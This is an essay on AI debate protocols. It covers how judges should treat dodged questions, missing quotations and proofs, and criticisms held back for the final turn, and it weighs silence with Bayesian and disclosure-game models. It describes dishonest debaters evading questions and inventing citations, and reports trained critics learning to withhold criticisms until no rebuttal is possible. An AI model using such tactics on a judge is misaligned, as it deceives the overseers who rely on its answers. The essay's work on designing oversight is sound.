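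One reader of the 2020 writeup suggested simplifying the version for human teams by putting the same yes-or-no question to both members of a team and declaring the other team the winner if the two answers differ. The same reader warned that a questioner could ask something so abstruse and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well answer it differently, such as a more sophisticated version of the old puzzle about a tree falling in a forest.

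Another reader pointed out that both team members could agree to answer "yes" to everything. The questioner could counter this by asking one of them "is the animal a dog?" and the other "is the animal not a dog?", so that two answers of "yes" would contradict each other. This works only for questions that are easy to reverse. Someone else replied that a questioner who expects a "yes" can word the question so that "yes" helps its own case.

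Letting the questioner choose which answer to show could also mislead the judge, which these comments don't mention. If an honest copy misunderstands a question and gives an unhelpful reply one time in twenty, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten copies will do so. The questioner could show the judge that reply and leave out the good ones. To prevent this, the rules could require the questioner to disclose how many copies it asked and how many of them answered.

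### When listeners miss a dodge

A well-designed question is of little use if the judge doesn't notice that a debater hasn't answered it. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested how often people notice. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. Some heard the moderator ask one speaker about health care, while others heard the moderator ask that speaker about illegal drug use. The speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Viewers then had to pick the question they had heard from four options.

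Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% remembered the question when the speaker answered it, but only 39% did when the speaker dodged the question about drugs. Many thought the moderator had asked about health care. Among viewers told to focus on how much they liked the speakers, 25% remembered the question about drugs, which is no better than guessing. Among those told to watch for whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered it.

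The dodge worked because the two topics were close. In a second experiment, some listeners heard the speaker give the health care answer to a question about the War on Terror. Of those listeners, 70% remembered the question, compared with 54% of those who heard the question about drugs. They also liked and trusted the speaker less. On a six-point scale, the average rating was 2.75 after the obvious dodge, 3.28 after the subtle one and 3.46 after a real answer. The difference between the last two was small enough to be chance.

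In the third experiment, a speaker who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s received an average rating of 2.78, while one who fluently answered the wrong question received 3.24. An honest debater that hedges or corrects itself might make a worse impression on a judge than one that smoothly changes the subject. The judge could guard against this by deciding whether a reply answers the question before considering how convincing it is.

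The most effective remedy was to keep the text of the question on screen while the speaker replied, which Rogers and Norton tested in their fourth experiment. Among viewers who saw the dodge about drugs, 88% of those shown the text remembered the question, compared with 39% of those who weren't. They suspect that vague captions such as "the economy" would help dodgers, because an answer to a similar question would seem to fit. The judge should therefore see the exact question, since a caption reading "density" in the ice debate would hide the difference between ice whose density varies from place to place and ice with a different overall density.

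These experiments measured whether people remembered the question, which is not quite the same as noticing that a reply fails to answer it. The participants were also watching or listening, while a debate judge can usually reread the transcript. When the researchers gave the health care answer to a separate group as text, 94% correctly matched it to the health care question. Readers may therefore catch many dodges that listeners miss. But these readers all knew the difference between health care and drugs, and a judge who doesn't understand floating may not be able to tell two questions about displacement apart.

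### Classifying replies automatically

A model could classify the replies for the judge. The best evidence on how well this works comes from CLARITY, a competition to classify politicians' answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The competition builds on a dataset that Thomas and other researchers published in 2024, with 3,445 questions and answers from 287 interviews with the US presidents George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers used ChatGPT to split such questions into single ones, and human annotators checked the result.

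The annotators gave each answer one of nine labels, which fall into three broader classes. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper on one of the competing systems, sets out the scheme:

- A clear reply gives the requested information explicitly.
- An ambivalent reply may imply an answer without stating it, stay too general, answer only part of the question, dodge it, or deflect to another point.
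- In a clear non-reply, the speaker declines to answer, claims not to know, or asks for clarification.

These nine labels, called evasion types, describe the form of an answer, not the speaker's motive. Somebody who truthfully says "I don't know" gets the same label as somebody who says it to hide something.

Three annotators independently classified the same 317 answers. The researchers measured their agreement on the labels with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, between 0.65 and 0.71 for telling ambivalent replies from either of those classes, and 0.43 for telling overly general answers from implicit ones. This suggests that people can reliably recognise an open refusal but often disagree about whether a vague reply has answered the question.

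Vague replies are also the most common. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper on another entry, reports that 59% of the answers in the training data were ambivalent, 31% clear replies and 10% clear non-replies. Its system's errors mostly came from confusing ambivalent replies with clear ones, as did those of human annotators.

The competition scored systems by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages a score for each class that combines the share of the system's labels that were right with the share of real cases it found. The best model from the 2024 research scored 0.68 on the three broad classes. In 2026, the best system scored 0.89 on new interviews, and the next two scored 0.85. On the nine detailed labels, the best system scored 0.68, no better than the organisers' baseline, and the runner-up scored 0.61. The organisers accepted a label if any annotator had chosen it,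 which made the task somewhat easier.

The winning system, by the team TeleAI, first chose which of the nine labels fitted an answer and then used that label to determine the broad class. Several other top systems did the same. A judge could likewise identify the kind of reply before deciding whether it counts as an answer. The second-placed system used GPT-5.2 and rechecked its less confident decisions, looking for ambiguous replies that had seemed clear and direct replies that had seemed ambiguous.

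False alarms matter most if a debater can lose points for a non-answer. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives detailed figures for the system that came third. On the new interviews, about 19% of the answers that its first stage labelled as clear non-replies were something else, and it missed about 17% of the real ones. A second stage improved the results, but an error rate near one in five would be too high for an automatic penalty, and clear non-replies are the class that people find easiest to recognise.

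Newer models may well do better, but people would still disagree about what a vague answer amounts to, which limits how far anyone can trust the labels. The interviews also differ from AI debates in ways that could matter. The interviewees were presidents, and Thomas and colleagues cite research by Peter Bull, who found that politicians explicitly answered 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, while other people answered 70–89%. Recognising an evasive answer about buoyancy also takes some knowledge of buoyancy, so a weak model may have the same trouble as a lay judge. Thomas and colleagues warn against using such systems as stand-alone evidence about a politician.

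### Refusals, partial answers and faulty questions

CLARITY's labels are a useful starting point for a debate judge, but a fair rule needs an additional label for a debater who rightly rejects the question. Suppose the dishonest debater asks, "How far does the water rise when the ice cube melts?" The honest reply is that it doesn't rise. A judge who expected a number might mistake this correction of a false assumption for a refusal. Debaters could also ask such loaded questions on purpose.

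Barnes and Christiano had a similar difficulty with the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so neither "true" nor "false" seems right. They changed the rules so that debaters argue about which answer to a question is better, not about whether a claim is true. An honest debater can then propose a better answer than the ones on offer. True-or-false cross-examination prevents this unless it includes another option.

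The table applies these distinctions to the question "Does uneven density change the final water level when floating ice melts?" The last row instead uses the faulty question about how far the water rises.

| Reply | Closest CLARITY label | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | Explicit reply | Accept it as an answer, right or wrong |
| "I won't answer that." | Declining to answer | Record a refusal |
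| "I don't know." | Claiming ignorance | Record it separately from a refusal |
| "What do you mean by uneven?" | Clarification | Have the questioner reword the question |
| "Not if the dense part is at the bottom." | Partial answer | Ask about the remaining cases |
| "Uneven density makes the ice tilt." | Dodging or deflection | Point out the mismatch and ask again |
| "It doesn't rise at all." | None for a rejected premise | Treat the objection as a claim that the opponent can dispute |

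The reply about tilting is the hardest to catch because it is true, is about uneven density, and sounds expert. Like the health care answer in Rogers and Norton's experiments, it answers a similar question instead of the one asked. A judge can test such a reply by trying to complete the sentence "So the debater's answer is that the water level…" from the reply alone. If the judge can't, the debater hasn't answered the question.

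The judge should treat a partial answer differently from an evasion because it commits the debater to something. For example, a debater who says the level stays the same if the dense part is at the bottom can't later claim that uneven density always changes the level. The judge should hold the debater to that commitment and treat only the rest of the question as unanswered.

### A protocol for asking and classifying

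A debate rule could combine these findings in four steps:

1. **Ask.** The questioner quotes the words at issue and asks one question about them. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from the moment it wrote those words. The judge sees the exact question next to the reply, and learns how many copies the questioner asked and how many answered.
2. **Rephrase.** If the reply asks for clarification or objects to the wording, the questioner rewrites the question to deal with that. A new objection earns another rewrite, up to a limit fixed in advance. Repeating an objection that the questioner has already dealt with does not.
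3. **Offer fixed options.** If the reply is still unclear, the debater must choose from a list. The list contains the possible answers, "I don't know because…" and "the question is faulty because…". The debater has to complete the sentence if it chooses either of the last two.
4. **Classify.** The judge decides what kind of reply it is and points to the words that show this. A model may suggest a label, but the judge makes the decision. If the judge can't tell whether the debater has answered, the reply doesn't count as a non-answer.

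The fixed options are meant to reduce vague replies. CLARITY's annotators agreed almost perfectly when distinguishing clear replies from clear non-replies, but much less on replies that fell in between. A debater that has to choose from a list has less opportunity to give an in-between reply. This is an inference from interviews with presidents, so a developer should check it on real debates before relying on it.

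Letting debaters call a question faulty protects honest ones, and requiring them to give a reason means they can't easily use this option to evade the question. The questioner can accept the reason and fix the question, or dispute the reason and leave the judge a narrower point to decide.

In the iceberg debate, the options would be "the ice and the air", "only the ice", "I don't know because…" and "the question is faulty because…". Suppose the dishonest debater chooses the last and says that displacement depends on weight, not on which parts take up room. The objection is reasonable, so the questioner changes the question to "By weight, does the iceberg displace more water after the air escapes?" Air weighs almost nothing, so answering "yes" would be false and answering "no" would give up the claim that displacement increases. If the debater again replies that displacement depends on weight,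 the judge can record a refusal, because the questioner has already accepted that objection.

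## When checkable detail is missing or comes too late

A debater can withhold evidence without dodging a question, as when it cites "a known buoyancy effect" in the melting-ice debate but doesn't give the calculation. If nobody asks for it, the judge has no question and reply to compare and can only notice that some detail it might have expected is missing.

A gap like this is informative when four conditions hold:

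- The detail would exist if the claim were true.
- The debater has it.
- The debater had room to give it.
- Giving it was cheap, both in effort and in space that the debater could have used for something better.

When all four conditions hold, a debater with a true claim would normally have included the detail, so its absence is a reason to doubt the claim. The buoyancy claim meets all four. A known effect has a known explanation, which a debater who relies on the effect should know and can give in a sentence or two. By contrast, an honest debater who claims that a character in a story never mentions her brother has no quotation to offer, because the claim is about what the story leaves out.

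A debater that leaves out a detail still has it, unlike a company that has deleted its emails, so a judge who is unsure can ask for the detail before inferring anything.

### Theorems without proofs

Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics solver, called Alice in the prompts, against a critic, and gave the judge a strict rule about missing proofs. Alice could use standard definitions and facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. But if she cited a more advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution "without providing a complete proof of the cited result, her solution is incorrect". The judge decided what counted as advanced. The researchers also warned the judge that Alice "might attempt to cite non-existent results as facts".

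The rule makes sense because nobody in the debate could look anything up. A solver could invent exactly the lemma its argument needs, and a weak judge could not tell it from an obscure real one. Requiring a proof takes away that advantage. It also helps when the solver misstates a real theorem, since the proof of the misstated version should contain an error that the judge or critic can find.

The rule also requires judges to reject some correct solutions. Suppose a solver uses Fermat's Last Theorem to rule out one case of a problem. The theorem's proof is more than a hundred pages long and well beyond undergraduate level, so the judge would have to mark the solution incorrect even if the final answer was right. This conflicts with the judge's main task in the study, which was to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A missing proof is some evidence that the answer is wrong, but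 the rule makes it conclusive.

The harm was probably small in this study. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, so an honest solver could usually avoid advanced theorems. The solver's first turn also had no word limit, which left room for a proof. In a debate about research mathematics, proving every cited result could take longer than the rest of the debate, and honest solvers would routinely fail.

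The researchers included the rule in a prompt for a deliberately misleading solver but not in the ordinary solver's instructions. The ordinary solver knew that an opponent would scrutinise its work, and training could teach it to avoid citations. But early in training, it could lose for breaking a rule it had never seen. A rule-writer can easily avoid this by giving debaters the same rule as the judge.

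A rule about citations also misses unsupported claims that cite nothing. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. A solver trained without a critic assumed that letter 9 would arrive right after lunch and be typed first, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might type some older letters before it arrives. The judge accepted 128, and the rule did not apply because the solver had cited no theorem.

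Kenton and colleagues did not measure the effect of the rule. They gave it to the judge in the versions with and without a critic, so comparing those versions can't show whether it helped. A less severe rule could require the solver to state a cited theorem exactly, say where to find it, and prove it only if the critic disputes it. The rule would also have to limit how many citations the critic could dispute, because otherwise the critic could demand a proof of every one.

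### Claims without quotations

In debates about a text, a quotation can serve as proof. Michael and colleagues let debaters mark passages from the story as certified quotations, which the judge saw highlighted in yellow. A separate panel showed these passages in the order they appeared in the story. The judge could therefore see which claims lacked a quotation, but not whether a suitable one existed.

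In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built a similar system for AI debaters. Debaters put their quotations between tags, and a program compared them with the story, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. The judge then saw each quotation marked as verified if the words matched and unverified if they didn't. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations, and told debaters to point out when an opponent's argument contained no direct quotations.

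Human judges who read these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, and AI judges 76%. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, they were right 78% and 54% of the time. The researchers tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates with AI judges in which debaters could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because debaters defending the wrong answer could lie more easily, and highest with quotations alone. Any free text seemed to help the dishonest side. But this comparison removed the whole quotation system, so it can't show whether telling debaters to point out missing quotations made a difference.

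These results come from 2023 and 2024, and later work has been less consistent. Khan and colleagues had already found that debate didn't help when the judge had the same information and abilities as the debaters. According to Kenton and colleagues' literature review, a 2024 study led by Kenton reported mixed results when debaters had no text that the judge lacked. In 2026, Elasky and others found that debate between models with no special training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A quotation system works best when the answer is in a text the judge hasn't read.

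Quoting more text doesn't show that a debater is right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, single human experts quoted about 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for two human debaters together, yet judges were less accurate with the single experts. The researchers suggest that a single expert needs more evidence because nobody else vouches for their claims, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more believable if the opponent can't refute it. Judges in the debates may therefore have treated an opponent's silence as support for a claim.

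A judge can decide whose silence matters more by asking which side could settle the point with one quotation. A debater who claims that the captain left the ship could prove it with a single passage, so failing to quote one counts against that debater. If the claim is instead that the captain never left, the opponent could disprove it with a single passage, and failing to produce one supports the claim.

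With only one expert, the judge can't make this comparison. If the expert produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether it is hiding some or none exists. In Khan and colleagues' single-expert sessions, hidden evidence contributed to 74% of human judges' errors.

A missing quotation can also reflect a lack of skill. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. Among the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer chose quotations poorly in 67%, and the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26%. Some AI judges also believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, so labeling quotations as verified or unverified doesn't ensure that judges use the labels correctly.

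### When there is no room for the detail

Word limits can make missing detail almost useless as evidence of dishonesty. Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words because AI judges favoured longer arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater makes three false claims of 15 words each, and the honest debater needs a 40-word quotation and 20 words of explanation to refute each one. Refuting all three takes 180 words, so the honest debater must drop at least one quotation or one whole refutation. A judge that penalised missing quotations would penalise the honest debater, while the dishonest one would still have 105 words left.

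Debaters in real experiments have been short of space too. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. Human debaters used about 660 on average, including about 180 of new quotation, which left room to quote only about 70 more characters.

Kenton and colleagues limited critics to 50, 100 or 150 words and acknowledged that this could stop critics from explaining subtle errors. Removing the limit would have caused another problem, because in early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every debate.

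A critic can still make a short criticism checkable by saying exactly where to look. In one debate, the solver had calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that three positive numbers could never produce. The critic, limited to 100 words, identified the value and pointed out that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. It gave no proof, but the judge could work through the equation to confirm the point.

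In another debate, the critic asked the judge to examine the solver's calculus carefully but named no error. One version of the critic's instructions told it to do this if it couldn't find a mistake. Naming an error would have taken only a few words, so the critic's failure to do so was good evidence that it hadn't found one, and weaker evidence that there was none to find. The solver defended the calculation in its reply, and the judge correctly ruled for the solver.

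A judge should check how a debater used its space before holding a missing detail against it. The debater had room for the detail if it stopped well short of the limit or spent half its turn repeating itself, but the omission means little if it used a full turn on stronger points. A rule-writer can avoid most of this guesswork by letting the opponent or the judge request one specific quotation or step, with a separate word allowance for the reply. The word limit is then no excuse for failing to produce the detail.

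### Checking the wrong claim

A small experiment in 2026 found that a few checks could make AI judges less accurate, so judges who can check claims may still need adverse inferences.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, then generated 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both debaters had the description, but the judge did not. After reading a debate, the judge could ask another copy of the model, which also had the description, whether the text supported a claim. This checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either a fourth copy of the 70B model or a much smaller 8B model.

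The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates in each case.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

For the 70B judge, two checks raised dishonest wins from about 6 to 30. Twenty checks reduced them to none, but the experimenter tried this on only 39 debates, in which a judge with no checks would be expected to make about one mistake. The changes for the 8B judge were smaller relative to its starting point, and some may be due to chance.

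The experimenter read the debates that judges had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, it had checked a claim from the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, then treated the confirmation as support for that debater's answer. A judge of the ice debate could make the same mistake by confirming that melting ice releases air from a bubble, which is true but doesn't make the water rise.

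The 70B judge more often checked a true or nearly true claim from the honest debater and was told it was false. In one case, it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", in effect drawing an adverse inference from the omission, and the judge held the answer against the honest debater. This kind of error accounted for about 60% of the debates in which checking misled the 70B judge.

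A better checker might prevent many of these errors, but the experimenter did not test one. A judge can guard against irrelevant confirmations by writing down, before each check, how a "yes" and a "no" would each change its view of the answer. If neither would change it, the check is useless. The judge should also treat "not addressed" as a missing detail and apply the four conditions to it, because a short description omits many true things.

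### Criticisms saved for the last turn

A debater can also hold back a detail until nobody can respond. For example, a critic can save its best criticism for the last turn, so that the judge hears it without the solver's reply. A former competitive debater, writing in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), reports that critics learned to do this in training experiments by Wells and others.

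A critic can gain by waiting to raise a flaw until the solver can't reply. Suppose, for illustration, that a real flaw persuades the judge 80% of the time without a reply and 70% with one, while a made-up flaw persuades the judge 60% of the time without a reply and 20% with one. Waiting then gains the critic 10 percentage points with the real flaw and 40 with the made-up one. An honest critic would wait too, so a late criticism isn't necessarily false, but the judge should trust it less because nobody has tested it.

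A rule against non-answers could make the problem worse. If a judge counts every unanswered criticism against the solver, the critic gains even more by raising criticisms after the solver's last turn.

American policy debate, a competitive format for teams of two, deals with this by banning new arguments in the last four speeches. The team defending the proposition speaks first and last. In return, it must once answer two opposing speeches in a row. In high-school debates, this means replying to 13 minutes of argument in five minutes.

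A similar ban would be simple to add to AI debates, but the judge would have to distinguish a new argument from new support for an old one. It would also have to ignore a real flaw that the critic had only just noticed. Ignoring such flaws may be worthwhile in training, where the critic learns to raise them early, but less so when the verdict has to settle a question.

Ethan Elasky, who researches AI debate, proposed a more flexible version in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. Each side would set out its full case in its first speech, and could add an argument later only in direct response to something new. This would stop a critic from saving an objection to a step that the solver had already shown. But the rule suits only arguments short enough to set out in one speech, and debate theorists also want debaters to be able to explore arguments too large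 to write out in full, by following only the disputed branch. The rule could also encourage debaters to cram in every argument they can think of, much as policy debaters often speak at about 300 words a minute to fit more into their limited time.

Both debaters can instead write their turns at the same time, without seeing each other's. Khan and colleagues did this in every round, while Michael and colleagues did it only for opening statements. Writing simultaneously prevents one side from always having the last word, but either side can still save an argument for the final round, when the other can't reply.

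Elasky also suggested letting either debater give up part of its reward for another round, an idea from Barnes and Christiano's 2020 work. If both wanted to continue, chance would decide which one gave up the reward. In the hypothetical example, a reply raises the solver's chance of winning by 40 percentage points if the flaw is invented and by 10 if it is real. If another round requires giving up reward equivalent to 15 points, the solver should do so only when the flaw is invented. Its refusal would then be a reason to believe the criticism, because it had the chance to reply. This assumes that the solver knows whether the flaw is real and can predict how the judge will react.

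Extra rounds can help or hurt, depending on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic helped a deliberately weakened judge, but not their standard one. In Khan and colleagues' debates, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate as a judge after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same.

| Remedy | Effect on a saved criticism | Remaining problem |
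|---|---|---|
| No new arguments in the final turn | The judge ignores it | The judge also ignores real flaws found late |
| Full case in the first turn | The judge ignores it unless it answers something new | Very large arguments don't fit |
| Simultaneous turns | Both sides can use one | Neither side can reply in the last round |
| Paying for another round | The other side can buy a reply | Debates get longer, and weak judges may lose track |

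Judges can also cause the problem by stopping too soon. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges chose when to stop and lost a little of their score for each extra round. The penalty was small, equal to the benefit of raising the probability of the right answer from 80% to about 83%. Even so, in 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. Letting judges choose when to stop also makes it riskier for debaters to save an argument, because they can't be sure which turn will be their last.

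In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the rules could allow new criticisms in the critic's last turn but give the solver one short reply, restricted to those criticisms. The judge would still hear about real flaws, and the solver could expose invented ones. If the solver used the reply to discuss something else, the judge could fairly count that against the solver. If the rules allow no reply, the judge should infer nothing from the solver's silence about the critic's last turn.

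## How far a non-answer should shift the judge's belief

A judge who has recognised a non-answer and found no reason to disregard it must still decide how much weight to give it. That depends on how often debaters who are wrong fail to answer such a question, compared with debaters who are right. Both rates depend on what debaters expect the judge to conclude from a non-answer, a problem economists have studied since the early 1980s.

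### Calculating the shift

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the non-answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a debater is wrong, and that debaters fail to answer this kind of question 60% of the time when they are wrong and 20% of the time when they are right. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so a non-answer raises the odds that the debater is wrong to 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance. Out of 100 wrong debaters and 100 right ones, 60 and 20 fail to answer, so 60 of the 80 who fail to answer are wrong.

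Now suppose that debaters who are right fail to answer 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, and the chance that the silent debater is wrong rises only to about 55%. Debaters who are wrong behave as before, but their silence is now weak evidence. A rule-writer who studies only debaters who are wrong therefore can't tell how much a non-answer should count.

The judge's prior belief matters too. If the judge put the chance that the debater was wrong at 10% after the earlier arguments, a non-answer with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it to 25%, and the debater would still probably be right.

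A judge who counts non-answers against debaters must also give some credit for answers. With non-answer rates of 60% for wrong debaters and 20% for right ones, wrong debaters answer 40% of the time and right ones 80%, so an answer lowers the chance that a debater is wrong from 50% to 33%. When both debaters face the same question and exactly one of them is right, the judge can combine the evidence from both. If only one answers, the odds are 6 to 1, or 86%, that the one who didn't answer is wrong. If neither answers, the two non-answers cancel out. These figures assume that one debater's choice doesn't affect the other's.

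A judge can easily overcount repeated non-answers. Two of them would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, if they were independent evidence. If a debater ignored the first question because it tends to ramble, it will probably ignore the second for the same reason, so the second non-answer adds almost no evidence.

A rule-writer would have to measure how often wrong debaters and right debaters fail to answer, and a small sample isn't enough. If 12 out of 20 wrong debaters and 4 out of 20 right ones fail to answer, the estimated ratio of the two rates is 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 7.7. The chance that a debater who fails to answer is wrong could then be anywhere from 54% to 89%. With 200 debaters of each kind and the same rates, the range narrows to between 69% and 80%.

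Mistakes in recognising non-answers weaken the evidence further. Suppose the judge misses 17% of non-answers, about the same share of clear non-replies that the first stage of the third-placed CLARITY system missed, and mistakes 10% of real answers for non-answers. The judge would then record a non-answer for 54% of wrong debaters and 25% of right ones. The ratio between these rates falls from 3 to about 2.2, and the probability that the debater is wrong falls from 75% to 69%.

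### Why silence can mean the worst

In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom separately showed that silence can sometimes justify the most damaging inference possible. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their result as showing that parties reveal all their evidence if they can prove every true claim.

To see why, suppose that every debater holds one piece of evidence. Its quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and higher numbers help the debater more. The debater can show or withhold the evidence but can't alter it. The judge knows all this and estimates the quality of any evidence it doesn't see.

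1. Suppose that every debater stays silent. The judge's best estimate for each is the average, 0.5. Any debater whose evidence is better than 0.5 would gain by showing it.
2. Once those debaters show their evidence, silence means a quality below 0.5, and the judge's estimate falls to 0.25. Debaters between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by showing theirs.
3. Silence then means a quality below 0.25, so the estimate falls to 0.125, and more debaters speak up.

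The estimate halves at each step until every debater has a reason to show their evidence, except one whose evidence has quality 0. Economists call this process unraveling. Even a debater with evidence of quality 0.1 reveals it, because the judge would infer from silence that the evidence was worse.

The argument holds only if the judge knows that the debater has the evidence, the debater knows that the judge will be suspicious, and the debater can show the evidence without giving anything up. The case of the goldsmith who kept the chimney sweeper's jewel nearly met these conditions, but short text debates often don't.

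*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists two reasons why unraveling can fail: showing evidence may put a party at a disadvantage, or the judge may be unsure what the party could have shown. A word limit creates such a disadvantage. Suppose showing evidence lowers a debater's result by the equivalent of 0.1 in quality, so a debater whose evidence has quality 0.2 gets 0.1 by showing it. If everyone below 0.2 stays silent and the judge assigns silent debaters their group's average quality, 0.1, this debater gets the same result by staying silent. Debaters with weaker evidence do better by staying silent, so the judge shouldn't assume the worst about those who do.

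### When the debater may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied companies whose investors can't tell whether managers have information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. An AI debater could similarly pass for one that never found the relevant source.

One change to the earlier example shows this. Suppose only a share q of debaters have the evidence, and the rest can't prove that they have none. Showing evidence is still free, so a debater who has it shows it if its quality is above a threshold t and otherwise stays silent.

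The judge therefore sees two groups of silent debaters. Those without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all debaters, and the judge's best estimate for them is still 0.5, because they aren't hiding anything. Those hiding weak evidence make up a share q × t, and their average quality is t ÷ 2. The judge can't separate the groups, so it uses their weighted average:

estimate after silence = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × t × (t ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

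A debater exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

q × t² + 2 × (1 − q) × t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

| Debaters who have evidence | Threshold, and judge's estimate after silence | Silent debaters who have nothing to show |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
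| 90% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% |

If half of debaters have evidence, silence should lower the judge's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41. Even if 90% have it, the estimate falls to 0.24, still well above the worst case. A small chance that silence is innocent limits the drop considerably, because when most debaters with evidence speak up, the few without it make up a large part of the silent group.

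For a judge, q is the chance that the debater could have answered the question. It is close to 100% when the question is about what the debater meant by its own words, so silence can count heavily against the debater. It is lower when the question is about an obscure source, so silence should shift the judge's belief less.

### What an opponent adds

These examples involve one party and a judge, whereas a debate has two parties who want opposite verdicts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between such parties may be unnecessary for bringing out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, including about what the parties want. By being suspicious of silence, that decision-maker can make a single party reveal everything. If the decision-maker lacks those advantages, competition isn't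 generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central point that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. In the ice-cube debate, the honest debater wants the judge to know that the water level stays the same. If it can prove this, the judge doesn't need to infer anything from the dishonest debater's silence. An adverse inference is more useful when the honest debater lacks the necessary detail, or can't explain it in a way that a judge who doesn't understand floating can check.

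*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies a case in which the two parties may not know all the facts. An arbitrator has to decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff, and can verify what they submit but not how much they know. Shin writes that the unraveling argument then has "no force", but finds that the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule based on a single set of probabilities for the possible facts.

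A small example shows how a burden of proof can arise in such a dispute. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to favour debater A or debater B. A has it 90% of the time and B has it 50% of the time. Each debater shows it if it helps their case, and in this debate neither shows it. If the measurement favoured A, there would be a 10% chance of both staying silent, because A lacks it 10% of the time. If it favoured B, that chance would be 50%. The odds are therefore 5 to 1 that the measurement favours B, even though B hasn't shown it either.

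In effect, the better-informed debater has to prove its case. If the debaters are copies with the same knowledge, the two figures are equal and silence from both favours neither side.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, considered a decision-maker that averages the evidence it sees without adjusting for what is missing. In their example, one side wants a high estimate and the other a low one. One fifth of each side's measurements are 9s and four fifths are 4s, so the true average is 5. The first side shows only its 9s and the second only its 4s. With 100 measurements each, they show 20 nines and 80 fours, which also average 5.

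This works because the side with less favourable evidence shows less. If each side can instead spread its full share of attention over whatever it chooses to show, the 9s and the 4s count equally and the average rises to 6.5. Similarly, a debater with a fixed word allowance can replace a missing quotation with more about its best one. Debate rules could prevent this by reserving space for each detail the judge requests and leaving that space blank if the debater doesn't supply it. Cao and Sun's result concerns numerical estimates from large pools of evidence, so it applies to arguments only by analogy.

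Making the judge more alert to withheld evidence can also backfire. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled a court in which one party may question the other to persuade the court that its opponent withheld relevant information. They found that, without appropriate safeguards, such questioning made the court's decisions worse.

### How people read silence

People in experiments are often less suspicious of withheld information than disclosure theory assumes judges will be. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), participants acting as senders could reveal or withhold a piece of private information, and those acting as receivers had to respond. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what senders withheld, unless they received repeated feedback.

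On average, the senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and senders who expected more trust withheld more. A judge who trusts silence too much therefore also leads debaters to stay silent more often. Suppose every debater has evidence, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge always treats silence as evidence of quality 0.3. Every debater whose evidence is below 0.3 then stays silent, and the average quality of their evidence is only 0.15.

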